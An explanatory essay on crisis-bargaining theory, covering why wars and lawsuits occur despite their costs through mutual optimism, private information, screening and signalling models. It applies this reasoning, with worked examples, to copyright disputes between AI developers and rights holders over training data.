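# Why parties fight instead of contracting: crisis bargaining when they disagree about value and the chance of winning

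## Why is a costly fight a puzzle at all?

Crisis bargaining is negotiation in which either side can break off talks and impose a costly fight on the other. The idea comes from international relations, where the fight is a war, but it also applies to lawsuits that go to judgment. Either kind of fight settles who gets what, but it uses up money, time or lives that an agreement on the same terms would have saved. Political scientists and economists therefore ask why parties fight instead of agreeing. One set of explanations is that the parties disagree about what the contested good is worth or who would win, often because each knows something the other does not. Scholars have applied this explanation to wars and litigation for decades. A newer application is to disputes between developers (companies that train AI models) and rights holders (people and companies that own the copyright in works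 that developers use, or want to use, for training).

In the 1960s, Thomas Schelling described most conflicts as bargaining situations. The political scientist James Fearon gave the puzzle its best-known form in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), which starts from the fact that wars are costly yet keep happening. Two easy explanations are that leaders may be irrational, or that the leaders who order a war may leave soldiers and citizens to bear the costs. Fearon sets both aside, although he thinks the second matters a great deal in practice, and asks whether rational leaders who do consider the costs could still end up fighting.

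### The bargaining range

Suppose two people have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30 to each of them. Neither should accept less than $30 in the negotiation, so $30 is each person's reservation value, the worst deal they would take. The two reservation values add up to $60, which leaves $40 of the $100, the same amount the war would cost them in total. In whole dollars, every split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 therefore leaves both people better off than a war.

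Fearon's general version replaces the $100 with a good of size 1. Let x be the share that goes to party A, so that party B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A takes the whole good with probability p, and B takes it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount c(A) and B an amount c(B), both greater than zero. For parties who care only about the average outcome:

- A expects p − c(A) from fighting, so A prefers any deal in which x > p − c(A).
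- B expects 1 − p − c(B) from fighting, so B prefers any deal in which 1 − x > 1 − p − c(B). Rearranged, that is x < p + c(B).

Both conditions hold for every x between p − c(A) and p + c(B). This interval is the bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. In the $100 example, p is 0.5 and each cost is 0.2, so the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

The width of the range is c(A) + c(B), and p does not appear in it. Lopsided odds therefore change the terms of the deal but give neither side a reason to fight, although people often blame wars on an imbalance of strength. Suppose A had a 90 percent chance of winning the $100 instead of a 50 percent chance. A would now hold out for at least $70. B would expect $10 − $20 from a war, a loss of $10, and so would rather hand over the full $100 than fight. Deals that give A between $70 and $100 are still possible, though they are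 worse for B than those available at even odds.

Fearon measures the costs of fighting, c(A) and c(B), against the value of winning, so each reflects how much a party cares about the good as well as how much damage it expects. Two states with little to gain from beating each other have large values of c, even if neither expects to suffer much. A party that does not know how much its opponent wants the good therefore does not know where the bargaining range ends.

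Fearon argues that war is a puzzle even when leaders judged the gamble worth taking, which many historians and political scientists would say was often the case. Whatever a fight decides, the parties could have had the same result without the losses from fighting, unless they enjoy fighting for its own sake. Suppose the two people fight over the $100 and A wins. A ends up with $80 and B is down $20. A doesn't regret fighting, since $80 is more than any split in the range would have given. But if B had simply handed over the $100 at the start, each of them would be $20 richer. The same holds, with the roles reversed, if B wins. Fearon calls this *ex post* inefficiency, meaning waste that is visible once the fight is over, even if the gamble looked attractive *ex ante*, before it began.

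B would never agree beforehand to hand over everything, because B might win the war. A deal that replaces the war has to compensate each side for the chance of winning it gives up. The costs that both sides save by not fighting make this compensation possible, and both sides know about those costs in advance.

### What the result assumes

The result needs three assumptions, none of which Fearon considers especially strong. One is that there is a single true probability that A would win, and that both parties know this, though they need not know the number. Their estimates may conflict, and if both are optimistic enough, their demands can add up to more than the whole good. Still, two rational parties should realise that only one probability can be right, and that some deal must therefore be better for both than fighting. This looks like the most delicate of the three assumptions, since the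 parties can know that such a deal exists without knowing what its terms are.

The parties must also not be risk-seeking, meaning that each must like a sure half at least as much as a coin toss for all or nothing. If both are risk-averse, there are deals they both prefer to fighting even if fighting has no costs. A risk-seeking party might reject every split, but Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler who keeps accepting bets until the state is gone. He doubts that many leaders have had such preferences, though Hitler may be an exception.

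Finally, the good has to be divisible, so that some feasible split falls inside the range. If it can't be divided, as with a throne, a side payment can often compensate the party that goes without it.

Two familiar explanations of war are therefore incomplete. The first is that both sides expected to gain. In the $100 example, each person does expect to come out $30 ahead by fighting, but 39 different whole-dollar splits would leave both of them better off than that. The second is that nobody could stop them. This is the argument from anarchy, which Kenneth Waltz made famous in *Man, the State, and War*. It explains why states are free to use force, but not why they would choose force over a deal that avoids the losses of war.

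Fearon is left with three possible explanations. First, the parties may have private information about their strength or willingness to fight and a reason to misrepresent it, since the side that seems tougher tends to get better terms. Without that reason, they could share the information and find a deal. Second, they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer to fighting fails because one side would later have reason to break it. Third, the good may be indivisible, which Fearon accepts as logically possible but finds less convincing than the other two explanations.

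### From war to lawsuit

Fearon says in a footnote that his analysis of disagreement about relative strength is "exactly parallel" to work in law and economics on bargaining before trial. In a lawsuit, the claimant's chance of winning replaces the odds of military victory, damages replace territory, legal fees replace the costs of war, and a settlement or a licence replaces the treaty.

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, sets out the courtroom version in terms of the least a claimant would accept and the most a defendant would pay. Suppose the claimant would win an amount w with probability p. The claimant's reservation value is then pw − c(A), the expected judgment minus the claimant's own cost of going to trial. The defendant's is pw + c(B), the expected judgment plus the defendant's own legal costs.

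In Shavell's example, both sides expect a judgment of $50,000, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. The claimant should accept anything above $40,000, and the defendant should pay anything below $60,000. The $20,000 gap is the sum of the two legal bills, just as the gap in Fearon's example is the sum of the two sides' costs of war. Such a gap exists whenever the two sides hold the same beliefs about the trial.

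In US tort cases (claims over accidents and other civil wrongs), Shavell estimates that the two sides together spend about one dollar on litigation for every dollar that claimants receive, with each side bearing roughly half. Shavell notes in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare* (2026) that legal disputes commonly end in settlement, which is unsurprising when litigation costs this much. The puzzle is why some disputes still go to judgment.

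Lawsuits differ from wars mainly in that a court enforces deals. Shavell defines a settlement as a legally enforceable agreement in which the claimant gives up the claim, usually in return for a payment. If the claimant takes the money and then sues again over the same matter, the defendant can use the agreement as a defense. States have no comparable authority above them. Commitment problems should therefore explain less about lawsuits than about wars, although a court can only enforce promises the parties have made. Indivisibility should also matter less, at least where the claim is for money.

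### Training data, licences and fair use

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. For a language model, the examples are mostly text, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) outlines how the model learns from them. The developer's software takes a passage and has the model predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The software then compares the predictions with the real text and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, so that the correct tokens become more likely. It repeats this across enormous numbers of passages. Models for images, video and music learn from their own kinds of examples in similar ways.

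Developers use automated tools to copy this material from websites, or they take it from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Some have downloaded whole books from pirate libraries. Developers also license material from publishers and specialised data suppliers. When they describe their data as "publicly available", they may mean only that anyone can find it on the internet, not that the owner has given permission.

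Much of it has an owner. US copyright law gives the owner of a work, who may be its author or a company that has acquired the rights, exclusive rights over it, including the rights to reproduce, distribute and adapt it. Developers copy works when they download them, convert and filter them, and load them for training. The Copyright Office concludes that these acts may infringe the owner's rights unless the developer has a licence or a defence.

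A licence is the owner's permission to do specified things that would otherwise infringe, usually in return for payment. A licence can cover future training, while a settlement resolves a claim over past copying, though one contract can do both.

Fair use is the main defence. It allows some copying without permission, and US courts decide whether a particular use qualifies by considering four factors that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act:

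1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the copier used, and how substantial that portion was;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

The statute does not weight the four factors or limit courts to them, so outcomes are hard to forecast. Federal trial courts in California accepted the defence for AI training in two cases in 2025, according to a client alert from the law firm Lowenstein (2026). In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a legal-search startup. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first US appellate decision on the question. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw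 Content Fight*. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) still listed the matter as unsettled in November.

In a training-data dispute, p is the chance that a court finds infringement and rejects the fair use defence. Suppose a rights holder claims $10 million, the chance of winning is one half, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. The expected judgment is $5 million, so the rights holder should accept anything above $4 million and the developer should pay anything below $6 million. If both sides accept those numbers, any price within that $2 million range should suit them both. Yet dozens of lawsuits over AI and copyright were pending in the United States when the Copyright Office published its report in May 2025.

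## How much disagreement does it take to rule out a deal?

In the $10 million dispute, the rights holder and the developer had a $2 million range of deals when both put the odds at one half. Suppose instead that the rights holder thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, and the developer puts that chance at 30 percent. The rights holder expects a judgment worth $7 million, less $1 million in costs, so it will take no less than $6 million. The developer expects to lose $3 million plus $1 million in costs, so it will pay no more than $4 million. No price suits both, although a trial would still waste $2 million.

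If the estimates were closer, at 55 and 45 percent, both sides would accept any price between $4.5 million and $5.5 million. At 60 and 40 percent, the range shrinks to a single price, because the least the rights holder would take and the most the developer would pay are both $5 million.

### The no-deal condition

Call the claimant R and the defendant D. R believes that it would win with probability p(R) and that winning would be worth V(R). D's estimates of the same two things are p(D) and V(D). If both care only about the average outcome:

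- R expects p(R)V(R) − c(R) from fighting, which is the least R would accept.
- D expects to lose p(D)V(D) + c(D), which is the most D would pay.

No deal exists when R's minimum is greater than D's maximum. Putting the costs on one side gives the condition

p(R)V(R) − p(D)V(D) > c(R) + c(D).

Disagreement rules out a deal only if the gap between the two sides' forecasts of the judgment is larger than the total cost of the fight, all of which a deal would save.

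Odds that both sides accept, however lopsided, change only the price of a deal. In Shavell's words, a trial requires a claimant who is "more confident than the defendant thinks he has a right to be". A deal can be ruled out even if R thinks it will probably lose. Suppose R gives itself a 30 percent chance of winning $10 million and D puts that chance at 5 percent. With costs of $1 million each, R wants at least $2 million and D will pay at most $1.5 million. If R expects to win less than D expects to lose, the gap is negative and the range of possible deals is wider than the costs alone would make it.

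### The early models

This explanation entered the economics of law through criminal cases. In US federal district courts in 1967, 13 percent of criminal defendants went to trial and 73 percent pleaded guilty. *An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (Landes 1974, first appeared in 1971) treats the guilty plea as a settlement in which the defendant gives up the chance of acquittal for a shorter sentence. If the prosecutor and defendant agree on the chance of conviction, both gain from a plea unless the defendant likes risk. Landes argues that trials can also happen because the prosecutor thinks a conviction is more likely than the defendant does.

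Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, applied the same reasoning to civil suits and called the cause "mutual optimism". When both sides have the same amount at stake, a trial happens only if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than one. Posner also subtracted the cost of reaching a settlement from what it saves, so expensive negotiation narrows the range of deals that both sides would accept. John Gould published a formal treatment in the same year. Shavell (1981), in *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial*, credited Landes, Gould and Posner with the basic analysis and extended it to disagreement about the size of the award and to different rules on legal fees.

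Geoffrey Blainey's *The Causes of War* makes the corresponding argument about war, that wars usually start when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon illustrates this with the $100 example. Fighting costs each person $20, so if both are certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting and will accept no less, but there is only $100 to divide. Less extreme optimism also rules out a deal once the two people's estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 percent. They would demand $55 each if both put their chances at 75 percent, but only $45 each at 65 percent, which would leave $10 to spare.

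The estimates that matter in a war include its cost, its length and the behaviour of allies, as well as the chance of winning, according to Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. A state that expects a war to cost little will hold out for more, even if it is realistic about its chance of winning.

Trials can happen even if people are not optimistic in general, as a numerical example from Posner shows. The amount at stake is 1,000, the claimant's true chance of winning is one half, and a trial costs the two sides together 100 more than a settlement. Claimants' and defendants' estimates of their own chances are spread evenly around one half, so overconfidence is no more common than underconfidence. If claimants and defendants meet at random, 69 percent of the cases settle. The rest go to trial because a hopeful claimant happens to face a defendant who is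 not worried enough to settle. When Posner narrowed the spread of estimates without moving the average, the settlement rate rose to 80 percent.

### Splitting the gap into odds and value

The gap can come from the odds, from the value of winning, or from both. It divides exactly into two parts:

gap = (average value × difference in odds) + (average odds × difference in value).

Here the average value is halfway between V(R) and V(D), the average odds are halfway between p(R) and p(D), and each difference is R's figure minus D's. If you multiply out the right-hand side, the terms that mix one party's odds with the other's value cancel, leaving p(R)V(R) − p(D)V(D).

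Suppose a rights holder thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning $100 million in court, while the developer thinks that chance is 30 percent and the award would be $60 million. A trial would cost each side $10 million. The rights holder expects an average judgment of $60 million, so it will accept no less than $50 million to settle. The developer expects an average judgment of $18 million, so it will pay at most $28 million. No settlement is acceptable to both because the $42 million gap between their forecasts exceeds the $20 million total cost of a trial.

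The average value is $80 million and the odds differ by 0.3, so disagreement about the odds accounts for $24 million of the gap. The average odds are 0.45 and the values differ by $40 million, so disagreement about value accounts for the other $18 million. Each part is the gap that would remain if the parties agreed on the average for the other question. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

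| What the parties believe | R's forecast | D's forecast | Gap | Deals possible with total costs of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree about both | 60 | 18 | 42 | None |
| They agree on an award of 80 but not on the odds | 48 | 24 | 24 | None |
| They agree on odds of 0.45 but not on the award | 45 | 27 | 18 | 35 to 37 |

The disagreement about the odds is therefore enough to block a deal by itself, unlike the disagreement about value. This depends partly on which estimate of the award the parties would agree on. If the developer convinced the rights holder that the award would be $60 million, the remaining disagreement about the odds would produce a gap of only $18 million, and a deal would be possible. If they agreed on $100 million instead, the gap would be $30 million.

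A large enough disagreement about the award can also block a deal by itself. In one of Shavell's examples, both sides think the claimant has a 60 percent chance of winning, but the claimant expects an award of $200,000 and the defendant expects one of $100,000. Going to trial would cost the claimant $30,000 and the defendant $20,000, so the claimant wants at least $90,000 to settle and the defendant will pay at most $80,000.

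Disagreement about the chance of winning and disagreement about the award can also offset each other. In an example from Shavell's 1981 paper, the claimant sees a 40 percent chance of winning $19,000, while the defendant sees a 50 percent chance of losing $10,000. The claimant thinks a win for the claimant is less likely than the defendant does, which reduces the gap between the claimant's expected gain and the defendant's expected loss by $1,450. Their disagreement about the award adds $4,050. The resulting gap of $2,600 is just more than the $2,500 a trial would cost, so the parties go to trial.

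### Wanting something more is not the same as expecting more

"Disagreement about value" can also mean that two parties agree on the facts but want the good to different degrees. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that is worth 100 to A and 60 to B. They agree that A has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them 10. A expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than 40 percent of the territory. B expects 30 − 10 = 20, a third of the territory's value to B, so it prefers any deal that leaves it more than a third. Any split that gives A between 40 and 67 percent is therefore better for both than fighting.

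In general, let the whole good be worth v(A) to A and v(B) to B. If they agree on the odds p, both prefer a deal to fighting whenever A's share lies between

p − c(A)/v(A) and p + c(B)/v(B).

This is Fearon's bargaining range with each side's cost written as a fraction of what the territory is worth to that side, so the range is never empty. The more A values the territory, the closer the lower end of the range gets to p, but it never reaches p. If the territory were worth 1,000 to A instead of 100, A would demand at least 49 percent instead of 40.

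This is consistent with the no-deal condition, which only covers deals in which D keeps the good and pays R to drop the claim. A big enough difference between V(R) and V(D) would satisfy that condition without ruling out other deals. Suppose the good is worth 200 to R and 60 to D, both put R's chance at 0.45, and fighting costs each of them 10. R won't drop the claim for less than 80, and D won't pay more than 37. But both would do better than fighting if R took the whole good and paid D 60 for it. R would come out 140 ahead instead of the 80 it expects from fighting, and D would have 60 instead of 23.

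In an ordinary sale, people trade because they value the item differently. If a house is worth $300,000 to its owner and $400,000 to a buyer, selling it creates $100,000 for them to share. Likewise, a developer and the owner of a collection of articles have a reason to sign a licence when the collection is worth more to the developer than the owner would lose by allowing its use.

Economists call a party's own taste or cost a private value. A common value is a single fact that matters to both sides, such as the damages a court would award. If R expects $200 million in damages and D expects $60 million, they are forecasting the same payment, and at most one of them can be right. They can't resolve the disagreement by giving the money to whoever values it more, because a dollar is worth the same to both. Conflicting beliefs about a common value can therefore rule out every deal, while different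 tastes can't as long as the parties can divide or transfer whatever the fight would decide.

### Stakes and costs

If the parties agree that a win is worth V, the condition becomes [p(R) − p(D)]V > c(R) + c(D). The same disagreement about the odds therefore matters more when the stakes are higher. In Shavell's illustration, a ten-point difference is worth $1,000 when the award would be $10,000, but $100,000 when the award would be $1 million, which is much more likely to exceed the legal bills. If p(R) is no greater than p(D), however, raising the stakes cannot cause a trial.

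Parties usually spend more on lawyers when more is at stake, which makes settling more attractive. If legal bills rose in exact proportion to the award, the size of a case would not affect whether it settled. Posner cites evidence that higher stakes lead to more trials. At the time, about 98 percent of automobile accident cases settled, while about 6 percent of medical malpractice suits went to trial. Posner suggests that malpractice had more trials because the law was newer and less tested, but larger claims could also explain the difference.

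The stakes may also differ between the sides. A trial is less likely when the defendant has more to lose than the claimant has to gain, because the defendant will pay more to avoid a judgment, and more likely when the claimant has more at stake.

Higher costs of fighting widen the range of deals both sides would accept or, if there are none, narrow the gap between the parties. Posner warns that reforms that make trials cheaper may therefore increase total spending on disputes, because more cases would go to trial. Landes similarly predicts that subsidising defendants' legal fees would increase the share of criminal cases that reach trial. Friedman and Wittman (2003), in *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, also found that higher trial costs reduce the chance of trial, in a model where each side has its own evidence about the likely judgment.

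### Risk

So far the parties have cared only about average outcomes. A party that dislikes risk will also give up some amount, called a risk premium, to avoid a trial's uncertainty. Spier and Prescott (2019), in *Contracting on Litigation*, add both sides' risk premiums to their legal costs, so a trial is worthwhile only if the gap in beliefs exceeds the total.

Shavell gives an example in which risk aversion changes the outcome. The claimant has $5,000 in savings, expects a 76 percent chance of winning $10,000, and would pay $1,000 in legal costs. The defendant will pay up to $6,500 to settle. A claimant who cares only about the average payoff expects $6,600 from a trial and refuses. Shavell's claimant is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of wealth, and would take any offer above about $6,050, so a settlement is possible.

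Risk aversion also complicates the effect of stakes, because higher stakes make a trial riskier. Landes showed that heavier sentences make trials more likely when the defendant is neutral towards risk or enjoys it, provided the prosecutor is more confident of a conviction than the defendant is. For defendants who strongly dislike risk, heavier sentences could make trials more or less likely.

Parties who can't agree on a settlement may still sign a high-low agreement, which fixes a minimum and a maximum payment before the verdict. Spier and Prescott describe a malpractice case in which such an agreement cut a $30 million jury award to $5.3 million. In their model, contracts that depend on the verdict reduce the number of full settlements. Such contracts let risk-averse parties limit their risk at trial and let parties who disagree bet on being right.

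### Who pays the lawyers

Under the usual American rule, each side pays its own legal costs. Under the British rule, the loser pays for both. This might seem to discourage trials by raising the price of losing, but each optimist expects the other side to pay. Let C be the total cost of the trial. R expects to pay C with probability 1 − p(R), and D expects to pay it with probability p(D). Together they expect to pay

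[1 − (p(R) − p(D))] × C.

Under the British rule, the total cost the parties perceive is less than C when R rates its chance of winning higher than D does. In the example with total costs of $20 million, where R puts that chance at 0.6 and D puts it at 0.3, the perceived cost falls to $14 million. If each side were certain of winning, the perceived cost would be zero.

For a $10 million claim with total costs of $2 million, the American rule rules out a deal once the two estimates are more than 20 percentage points apart. Under the British rule, about 17 points are enough, so a deal is easier to rule out. Shavell shows that the reverse holds when R rates its own chance of winning lower than D does but expects a much larger award. In the example with expected awards of $19,000 and $10,000, the parties go to trial under the American rule, but under the British rule any payment between $6,100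 and $6,250 would settle the case.

In 1973, by contrast, Posner argued that the British rule would on average leave the condition unchanged and would encourage risk-averse parties to settle, because it increases the difference between winning and losing. He also expected parties to estimate their chances more carefully when mistakes cost more. Shavell credits a later edition of Posner's textbook with the first proof that the British rule makes trials more likely when the parties agree on the award and care only about averages. But Shavell agrees with Posner that risk aversion makes trials less likely under the rule. The rule also discourages claims with a low chance of success, so the total number of trials could fall even if a larger share of the remaining suits went to trial.

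### What the condition leaves out

The condition identifies cases in which no deal is possible, but parties can also fail to reach a deal when one is possible. Posner assumed that such failures were rare. Friedman and Wittman found that trials can occur even when the defendant's evidence points to a higher judgment than the claimant's does, which is the opposite of mutual optimism.

The early models also take the parties' beliefs as given. Shavell expects these beliefs to be fairly close by trial, since lawyers on both sides know the same law and can investigate the same facts. Possible reasons for a lasting difference include natural optimism and legal arguments that each side withholds to surprise the other in court. The condition alone can't show which of these causes the disagreement, or whether rational people could disagree so much.

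It also does not explain why talking fails to bring the estimates together. Slantchev and Tarar call mutual optimism "only a starting point", because it explains why each side finds the other's terms unacceptable but not how the negotiations end in war. Spier and Prescott describe the litigants in the early models as stubborn, because learning that the other side disagrees does not change their minds. Offers and refusals both carry information. If the rights holder refuses a developer's offer of $4 million, the developer learns that the rights holder thinks it has a strong case, but in the early models the developer still believes that the rights holder has a 30 percent chance of winning.

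## Why don't the parties simply tell each other what they know?

A rights holder with a strong case could tell the developer so and explain why, instead of turning down a $4 million offer to show it. But a rights holder with a weak case would also like the developer to think its case is strong, because the developer would then pay more. A developer that understands this has little reason to believe either of them.

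Fearon shows how this problem makes diplomacy ineffective. Suppose state A is deciding how much of a disputed territory to seize, and state B can first announce which interests it would fight for. If A would seize less after a tough announcement, B would make one even if it had no intention of fighting, so A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves that when B loses nothing by making the announcement, A seizes the same amount whatever B says, leaving aside cases in which A chooses at random. The risk of war is therefore the same as if B had said nothing.

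Something like this happened in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not accept Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German secretary of state, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg concealed how firmly Germany backed Austria, because he would lose support at home and in Britain if Germany looked like the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking the British directly what they would do in a war. Fearon thinks the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was already hard for Austria and Germany to back down.

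A strong party can also have reasons to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew more than the Russians did about its own recently reformed army. Convincing the Russians that Japan was stronger than they thought might have won concessions. But they had no reason to believe a simple boast, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have stopped working. Litigants face the same choice when they decide whether to reveal a legal argument early or save it to surprise the other side in court. Fearon admits that nobody had yet worked out the theory of this kind of concealment, so his account rests more on the history than on a model.

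Parties also choose how much to find out. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa point out that most theories of war take the gap in information as given, although states spend money to learn about their own capabilities. For instance, Russia held its 1999 Zapad exercises partly to assess how aggressive its foreign policy should be.

### Fighting when a deal exists

If A can't rely on B's claims, it has to guess how strong B is. Slantchev and Tarar use a simple model to show how a sensible guess can lead to war. A and B are dividing a good of size 1, and B is unhappy enough with its present share to fight for more. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war. B knows whether it is strong or weak, but A knows only that B is strong with probability q.

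Suppose a strong B would win a war with probability 0.7, a weak B would win with probability 0.4, and war costs each side 0.1. A strong B then expects 0.6 from fighting and a weak B expects 0.3. A has only two offers worth considering. Offering B 0.6 guarantees peace, while offering 0.3 satisfies only a weak B. An offer in between gives a weak B more than it needs and still leads to war with a strong one.

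| A's offer to B | A's payoff if B is weak | A's payoff if B is strong | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 (after a war) | 0.7 − 0.5q |

The two averages are equal when q is 0.6. If A thinks a strong B is more likely than that, it makes the generous offer and there is no war. If A thinks a strong B is less likely, it offers 0.3, and a strong B fights. The general formula for the threshold, which Slantchev and Tarar call k, is

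k = (difference in winning chances) / (difference in winning chances + total costs),

or here 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6.

At q = 0.5, A expects 0.45 from the low offer and 0.4 from the generous one, so it makes the low offer and accepts an even chance of war. If they fight, A expects 0.2 and B expects 0.6. Any deal that gave B between 0.6 and 0.8 would have been better for both. A doesn't offer one because a weak B would take it too, and A would rather risk a war than give a weak B more than it would have settled for.

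The no-deal condition of the early models does not predict this war. At q = 0.5, A thinks on average that B would win with probability 0.55, so A would rather give up as much as 0.65 of the good than face certain war. A strong B would settle for 0.6, so a deal is available given what both sides believe. The same is true for any q between one third and 0.6. They fight because A wants a better deal than the one it knows B would accept. Slantchev and Tarar count this as war from mutual optimism, though other political scientists dispute the label.

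Higher costs make A less willing to risk war. If war cost each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold would fall to about 0.43, and an A that thought B equally likely to be strong or weak would offer enough to avoid war. Uncertainty about the other side's costs can cause war by itself. In a similar model by Fearon, A and B agree on each side's chance of winning, but A doesn't know B's costs of fighting. If A's own costs are not too high, its best choice usually carries some risk of war.

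A makes only one offer, even though B's refusal of 0.3 would show A that B is strong and that it would be better to offer 0.6. If B expected a second, better offer, a weak B would refuse the first one too. A's second offer might also still be too low. Slantchev and Tarar add a third possibility, so that B's chance of winning is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, with costs of 0.1 each. Say A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is the strongest type and a one-third chance that it is the middle type. A first offers 0.15, which only the weakest B would accept. After a refusal, A thinks there is a 47 percent chance that it faces the strongest B. If A could then make one final offer, it would choose 0.4, although only 0.65 would guarantee peace.

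### When the defendant knows more than the claimant

Lucian Bebchuk published a similar model of lawsuits in 1984. According to Daughety and Reinganum's *Settlement* (2012), most later work on settlement with private information builds on either Bebchuk's model or one that Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde published in 1986.

In Bebchuk's model, the defendant knows its chance of losing, p, but the claimant knows only that p lies between a and b. A win is worth J. The claimant makes one demand, and the case goes to trial if the defendant refuses it. The model is easy to solve if all values of p between a and b are equally likely.

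A defendant expects a trial to cost it pJ + c(D), so it accepts any demand up to that amount. Suppose the claimant demands xJ + c(D). Defendants whose chance of losing is greater than x accept, and those with a better case refuse. The claimant therefore has to choose x, and raising it slightly has two effects:

- Every defendant who still accepts pays more.
- A few defendants switch from settling to going to trial. Each of them would have paid xJ + c(D), but a trial brings the claimant only xJ − c(R) on average. The claimant loses the difference, which is the total cost of a trial.

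These effects balance when (b − x)J = c(R) + c(D), which gives

x = b − (c(R) + c(D))/J.

With a = 0.2, b = 0.8, J = 100 and total costs of 30, the cutoff is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the half of defendants whose chance of losing is below 0.5 go to trial. If each side's costs are 15, the claimant demands 65. Moving the cutoff up by one percentage point would raise the demand by 1. Half the defendants would pay the extra 1, for an average gain of 0.5 per defendant. But one defendant in 60 would switch to trial, and the claimant would lose 30 on each of them. That is an average loss of 0.5 per defendant, which cancels the gain.

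The claimant expects 42.5 from this strategy, more than the 35 it would get from a demand that every defendant would accept. So the claimant gains on average by demanding more, even though each resulting trial wastes 30.

Half the cases in this example go to trial, even though the forecasts are never far enough apart to rule out a deal. The claimant thinks its chance of winning is 50 percent on average, so before bargaining it should accept anything above 35. A defendant with a 30 percent chance of losing would pay up to 45. Even when the defendant's chance of losing is 20 percent, the lowest in the range, the gap between the two forecasts equals the cost of a trial and does not exceed it.

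Higher stakes make trials more likely. If J is 200 and the costs stay at 30, the cutoff rises to 0.65 and three quarters of defendants go to trial. If J is 50, they all settle. When more money is at stake, the claimant gains more from each defendant who agrees to a higher demand, while the cost of provoking a trial stays the same.

The claimant's uncertainty helps defendants with bad cases. A defendant with an 80 percent chance of losing settles for 65, but if the claimant knew the odds, it could demand 95. *Settlement and Trial* (Daughety and Reinganum 2014) calls this benefit an information rent. Defendants who go to trial don't receive it, since they pay exactly what a trial costs them. Claimants also win a smaller share of trials than they would if every dispute went to trial. In this example they win only 35 percent, because the defendants they would probably have beaten have already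 settled.

The model works the same way if the claimant has the private information and the defendant makes the offer. Suppose the claimant knows its damages, which could be anything from 40 to 100, and a trial costs each side 10. The defendant then offers 50, according to the formula in Daughety and Reinganum's 2012 survey. Claimants with damages of up to 60 accept, and the other two thirds go to trial.

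### When the informed party makes the offer

In Reinganum and Wilde's model, the party with private information makes the proposal. The claimant knows its damages and demands a sum, and the defendant must decide whether to believe the damages justify it. This is called signalling, while an offer meant to sort opponents, as in Bebchuk's model, is called screening.

Suppose damages are either 40 or 100, the defendant is sure to lose at trial, and a trial costs each side 10. A defendant who knew the damages would pay up to 50 in a weak case and 110 in a strong one. If the defendant always accepted a demand for 110, every claimant would make it. In the solution that Daughety and Reinganum describe, the defendant always accepts a demand for 50 and rejects a demand for 110 with probability

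r = (difference in damages) / (difference in damages + total costs) = 60/80 = 0.75.

A claimant with damages of 40 who demanded 110 would get it a quarter of the time and otherwise go to trial, which would leave it with 30. It would average 50, no more than it could get by asking for 50. A claimant with damages of 100 averages 95 by demanding 110, because a trial leaves it with 90. Each claimant therefore asks for the amount that matches its real damages. The defendant has no reason to change its behaviour either, because when damages are 100 it expects to pay 110 whether it settles or not.

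Here the defendant can infer the claimant's damages exactly from the demand. The defendant still refuses three times out of four, because if it stopped refusing, claimants with small damages would inflate their demands. On average, a claimant with damages of 100 ends up 15 worse off than if the defendant had known the damages from the start.

If damages can take any value above the minimum d(L), the chance that the defendant refuses a claimant with damages d is

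1 − e^(−(d − d(L))/C),

where C is the total cost of a trial. With total costs of 20, the defendant refuses 63 percent of the time when damages are 20 above the minimum and 95 percent of the time when they are 60 above it. Bebchuk's model has a sharp line between cases that settle and cases that don't. In Reinganum and Wilde's, some cases with almost any level of damages go to trial, though large claims do so more often.

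Real negotiations don't fit either model exactly, since both sides may have private information and either can make a new offer. Daughety and Reinganum concede that the results depend on who makes the proposal, but private information leads to some trials in both models. In both, trials become more common as uncertainty about the case widens and rarer as legal costs rise.

### Signals that a weak party can't afford

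The same calculation shows why a state may have to risk war to prove its strength. Suppose the numbers are the same, but B makes the demand. If A knew how strong B was, it would give up 0.5 to a weak B or 0.8 to a strong one rather than fight.

Suppose B could hold a military parade that cost the same whether B was strong or weak. A weak B would gain 0.3 by passing for a strong one, so the parade would have to cost at least 0.3 to deter it from doing so. A strong B that paid 0.3 would be left with 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 it could get by going to war, so it would skip the parade and fight.

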